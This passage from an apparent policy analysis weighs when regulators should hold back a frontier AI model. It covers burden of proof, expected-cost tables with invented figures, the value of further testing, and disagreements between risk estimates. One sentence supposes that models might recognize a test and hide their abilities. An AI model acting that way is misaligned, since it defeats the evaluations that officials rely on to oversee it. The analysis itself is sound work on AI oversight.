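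Under an adequate-evidence standard, shifting the burden of proof to the developer could help the developer. If adequate evidence again means 30%, the developer could end the hold by showing a 30% chance that the model is below the risk threshold. The hold would then stand only if the chance of danger was above 70%, instead of at least 30%. The developer's own safeguard tests might easily be enough to release the model.

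### When a month's delay is worth its cost

The official could also compare the cost of waiting with the harm it might prevent. Suppose, using invented figures, that a month's delay costs $200 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users, and that a dangerous model would cause a $20 billion disaster if released. If the month would let someone prevent the disaster, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is more than $200 million divided by $20 billion, or 1%. Unlike the earlier formula, this calculation counts the cost of delay even if the model turns out to be dangerous, but at these figures the results are almost the same.

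If the month would prevent only half of the expected harm, the chance of disaster would have to be above 2%. And if nobody used the month to test the model, improve its safeguards or protect its likely targets, the delay might only postpone the disaster.

#### The result must be able to change the decision

An extension for more testing is worthwhile only if the result might change what the official does. Suppose the official could also limit the model to vetted customers, which would prevent the disaster but cost $1 billion in lost benefits. Suppose too that the test will correctly show within the month whether the model is dangerous. The official would then release the model if it is safe and restrict it if it is dangerous.

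The table gives the expected cost of each choice, including both the harm and the lost benefits.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release now | Restrict now | Wait a month for the test | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $100 million | $1 billion | $205 million | Release |
| 3% | $600 million | $1 billion | $230 million | Wait |
| 90% | $18 billion | $1 billion | $1.1 billion | Restrict |

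For example, if the chance of danger is 3%, waiting costs the official $200 million for the delay plus an expected $30 million for the restriction (a 3% chance of paying $1 billion). Waiting is the cheapest choice when that chance is between about 1.1% and 80%. The delay isn't worth its cost below that range, because the test is too unlikely to reveal a danger, or above it, because the test is too unlikely to clear the model.

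The biology result might also be irrelevant if the hacking test had already persuaded the official to limit the model to vetted customers and a bad biology result would lead to the same limit. Waiting would then cost $200 million without changing the decision. The official could let the vetted customers start now and finish the biology test before deciding on a public release.

Real tests make mistakes. If a model has a 3% chance of being dangerous and the test never gives a false alarm, the test would have to catch about 35% of dangerous models to justify the month's delay. The detection rate might fall below that if models recognized the test and hid their abilities.

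The same 35% applies to the chance that a perfect test finishes on time, if the official would otherwise release the model at the end of the month. An agency that had already missed two deadlines might struggle to claim a 35% chance. A court or senior official considering a second extension could therefore ask how likely the test is to finish on time, even if the estimate of the model's danger hasn't changed.

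The developer would probably have to supply much of the information about the cost of delay, and it would have a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. It did estimate that monitoring its models took roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. An agency could ask for figures like that before the hold began, when the developer didn't yet know how large a cost would help its case.

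### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

A skeptic could reply that the calculation is only as reliable as its first column, and that nobody knows the chance that a model will cause a disaster because there is no long record of similar models and disasters from which to calculate it. An official could therefore choose a number that supports a decision already made for other reasons.

Small disagreements about each step can also produce a very large disagreement about the total. The table shows what two careful examiners might assume about the first year after release. These figures are invented too.

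| Step | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try a serious attack with the model | 10 | 20 |
| Chance that each gets past the safeguards | 5% | 20% |
| Chance that the attack then works on a real network | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that a successful attack becomes a disaster | 2% | 5% |
| Chance of a disaster, roughly | 0.1% | 4% |

The two examiners' estimates for each step differ by no more than a factor of four, but their totals differ by a factor of 40, so one would release the model and the other would delay it. The 3-in-10 score helps with only one step, the chance that an attack works, and even there the examiners have to guess how much real defenders would reduce that chance.

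This objection is a good argument against treating the final number as a measurement or writing a precise probability into a statute without a method for estimating it, but a less convincing one against estimating at all. Someone has to decide on day 30, and an official who releases the model is acting as if the risk were low enough, even if nobody writes down a number. Written estimates at least let the developer and a judge see which assumption produced the decision.

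A rough estimate can also be enough. If every plausible figure were between 5% and 50%, the examiners could disagree widely and still agree that a reliable test was worth waiting for. If every figure were below 0.5%, they could agree to release the model. Here the figures fall on both sides of 1%, so the calculation can't settle the case, and the outcome may depend on who carries the burden of proof.

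The estimates can still help the official choose what to test next. The examiners disagree most about the safeguards. If an outside team found that attackers got past them only 5% of the time, even the more worried examiner's total would fall from 4% to 1%, the level at which a month's delay is no longer clearly justified. A short extension to test the safeguards could therefore change the decision, while ten more runs of the hacking test probably would not.
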